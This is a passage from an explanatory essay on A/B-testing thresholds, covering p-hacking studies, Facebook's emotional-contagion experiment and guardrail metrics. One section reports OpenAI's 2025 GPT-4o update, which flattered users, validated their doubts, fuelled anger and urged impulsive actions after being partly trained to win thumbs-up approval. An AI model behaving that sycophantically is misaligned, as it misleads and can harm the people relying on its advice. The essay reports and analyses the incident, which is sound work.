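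A company has simpler remedies than a regulator, because it decides how its teams are rewarded. It can choose the metric and stopping rule before the test, and it can credit teams with the expected effect instead of the measured one, as part of Amazon did. Without such rules, a threshold of 0.20 that makes sense for the company may mainly benefit whoever runs the most tests.

### Do product teams p-hack?

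Changing an analysis or stopping a test to get a significant result is called p-hacking. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) examines 2,101 experiments for it, all run on Optimizely in 2014 from 916 customer accounts. Customers could check their results at any time. The dashboard declared a winner when the "chance to beat the baseline" reached 95%, which is a two-sided significance level of 0.10.

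The researchers had each experiment's daily results, so they could compare tests just below the threshold with tests just above it. Such tests are nearly identical, so a jump in the share that are stopped must come from the threshold. They estimated that 57% of experimenters with results near the threshold stopped because of it. Among the experiments these people stopped, the share of significant results with no real effect rose from 33% to 42%. In a version from later that year, Berman and colleagues estimated that 73% of experimenters stopped because of the threshold and that the share rose from 33% to 40%, so the first figure in particular depends on the method.

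One possible explanation is that many experimenters lack statistical training and the platform encouraged them to stop. Another is that some experimenters work for someone else and want a good result to show. An advertising agency that tests its own campaign wants to report a success, and an employee may want to look competent. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations. It also measured clicks anywhere on the page, the platform's default goal, which may not have been what every customer cared about.

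Later research found almost no p-hacking elsewhere. *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020) examined 2,482 experiments by 245 firms on another platform. Stopping experiments as soon as they reached 0.05 would leave an excess of p-values just below it, but the paper found no clear excess. The firms had a reason to stop there, since the dashboard changed a result from "pending" to "actionable" when it passed 0.05. The later journal article, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, used 2,270 experiments by 242 firms and again found essentially none, even when it included all the metrics, which gave more than 16,000 p-values. Its simulations indicated that the method would have detected a modest amount of p-hacking.

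The platforms and their customers differed. The second platform mostly served medium-sized and large online retailers, which lose money if they misread their results, and it displayed the metric they had chosen at the start. The journal article lists economic incentives and organisational learning as possible explanations. But none of these studies recorded how the experimenters were paid, so nobody has shown directly that rewards for launches cause p-hacking. Since firms evidently vary a lot, the evidence supports checking for p-hacking inside a company before loosening its threshold.

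### When low stakes are only low for the company

The case for p = 0.2 assumes that a bad product change does little harm. A company can easily believe this because it mostly measures harm to itself.

In 2014 researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some of the positive posts in certain users' news feeds and some of the negative posts in others'. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose slightly. Many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to change users' moods without asking them, and the journal published an expression of concern about consent.

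No launch threshold would have helped, because people objected to the test itself. The measured effect was tiny, which suggests that the average user suffered little. But an average can hide greater harm to a few vulnerable people, and even a harmless experiment can reduce users' trust. Comparing posts or clicks doesn't reveal either problem.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI then had no specific test for sycophancy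 and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A stricter alpha probably wouldn't have stopped the launch, since users may well have liked being flattered. The update also added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI had therefore partly trained the model to earn approval and then judged it by approval, which made the A/B test a poor independent check.

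OpenAI's GPT‑4o update was easy to reverse by the usual standard. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. But it couldn't undo whatever people had done on bad advice in the meantime. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 (an invented rate), a test with 100,000 users would contain about one case, which nobody would notice, while a week at full scale would produce about 5,000.

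### Guardrail metrics

Companies can look for harm with guardrail metrics, such as complaints, crashes or cancelled accounts, which a change isn't meant to improve but must not make worse. The usual rule is to block a launch if a guardrail gets significantly worse. A higher alpha makes this rule more cautious, because a false positive only delays a harmless change, while a false negative lets a harmful one through.

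Suppose 1% of a shop's visitors complain, and a new checkout page truly raises the rate to 1.05%. The shop tests the page with 119,000 visitors per group.

| Two-sided level for the guardrail | Chance of catching the harm | Chance of blocking a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | 48% | 10% |
| 0.40 | 65% | 20% |

A shop can sensibly use 0.20 for conversion, to find more improvements, and for complaints, to miss less harm. In return, it accepts more useless launches and more false alarms about complaints.

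With ten independent guardrails at 0.20, 65% of harmless changes will set off at least one alarm. The shop should therefore keep the list of guardrails short and respond to an alarm with a closer look or a second test instead of automatically rejecting the change.

For more serious harms, the shop can reverse the burden of proof and launch only if the data rule out an increase of 0.05 points or more. A *strict* alpha is then the cautious choice, because a false positive means declaring a harmful page safe. But to have an 80% chance of clearing a harmless page at a one-sided alpha of 0.025, the shop would need about 622,000 visitors per group, more than five times as many as it has.

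Guardrails also can't detect harm that nobody has thought to measure. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches if proxy measurements or testers' judgment indicated problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. A few testers' unease has no p-value, but it can justify a delay when waiting has little downside and the possible harm is large.

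The team that wants to launch should not choose the guardrails or the alpha used to test them. At an alpha of 0.05, the page that increases complaints will pass the guardrail test 77% of the time, and the team can then truthfully report that the test found no significant increase.
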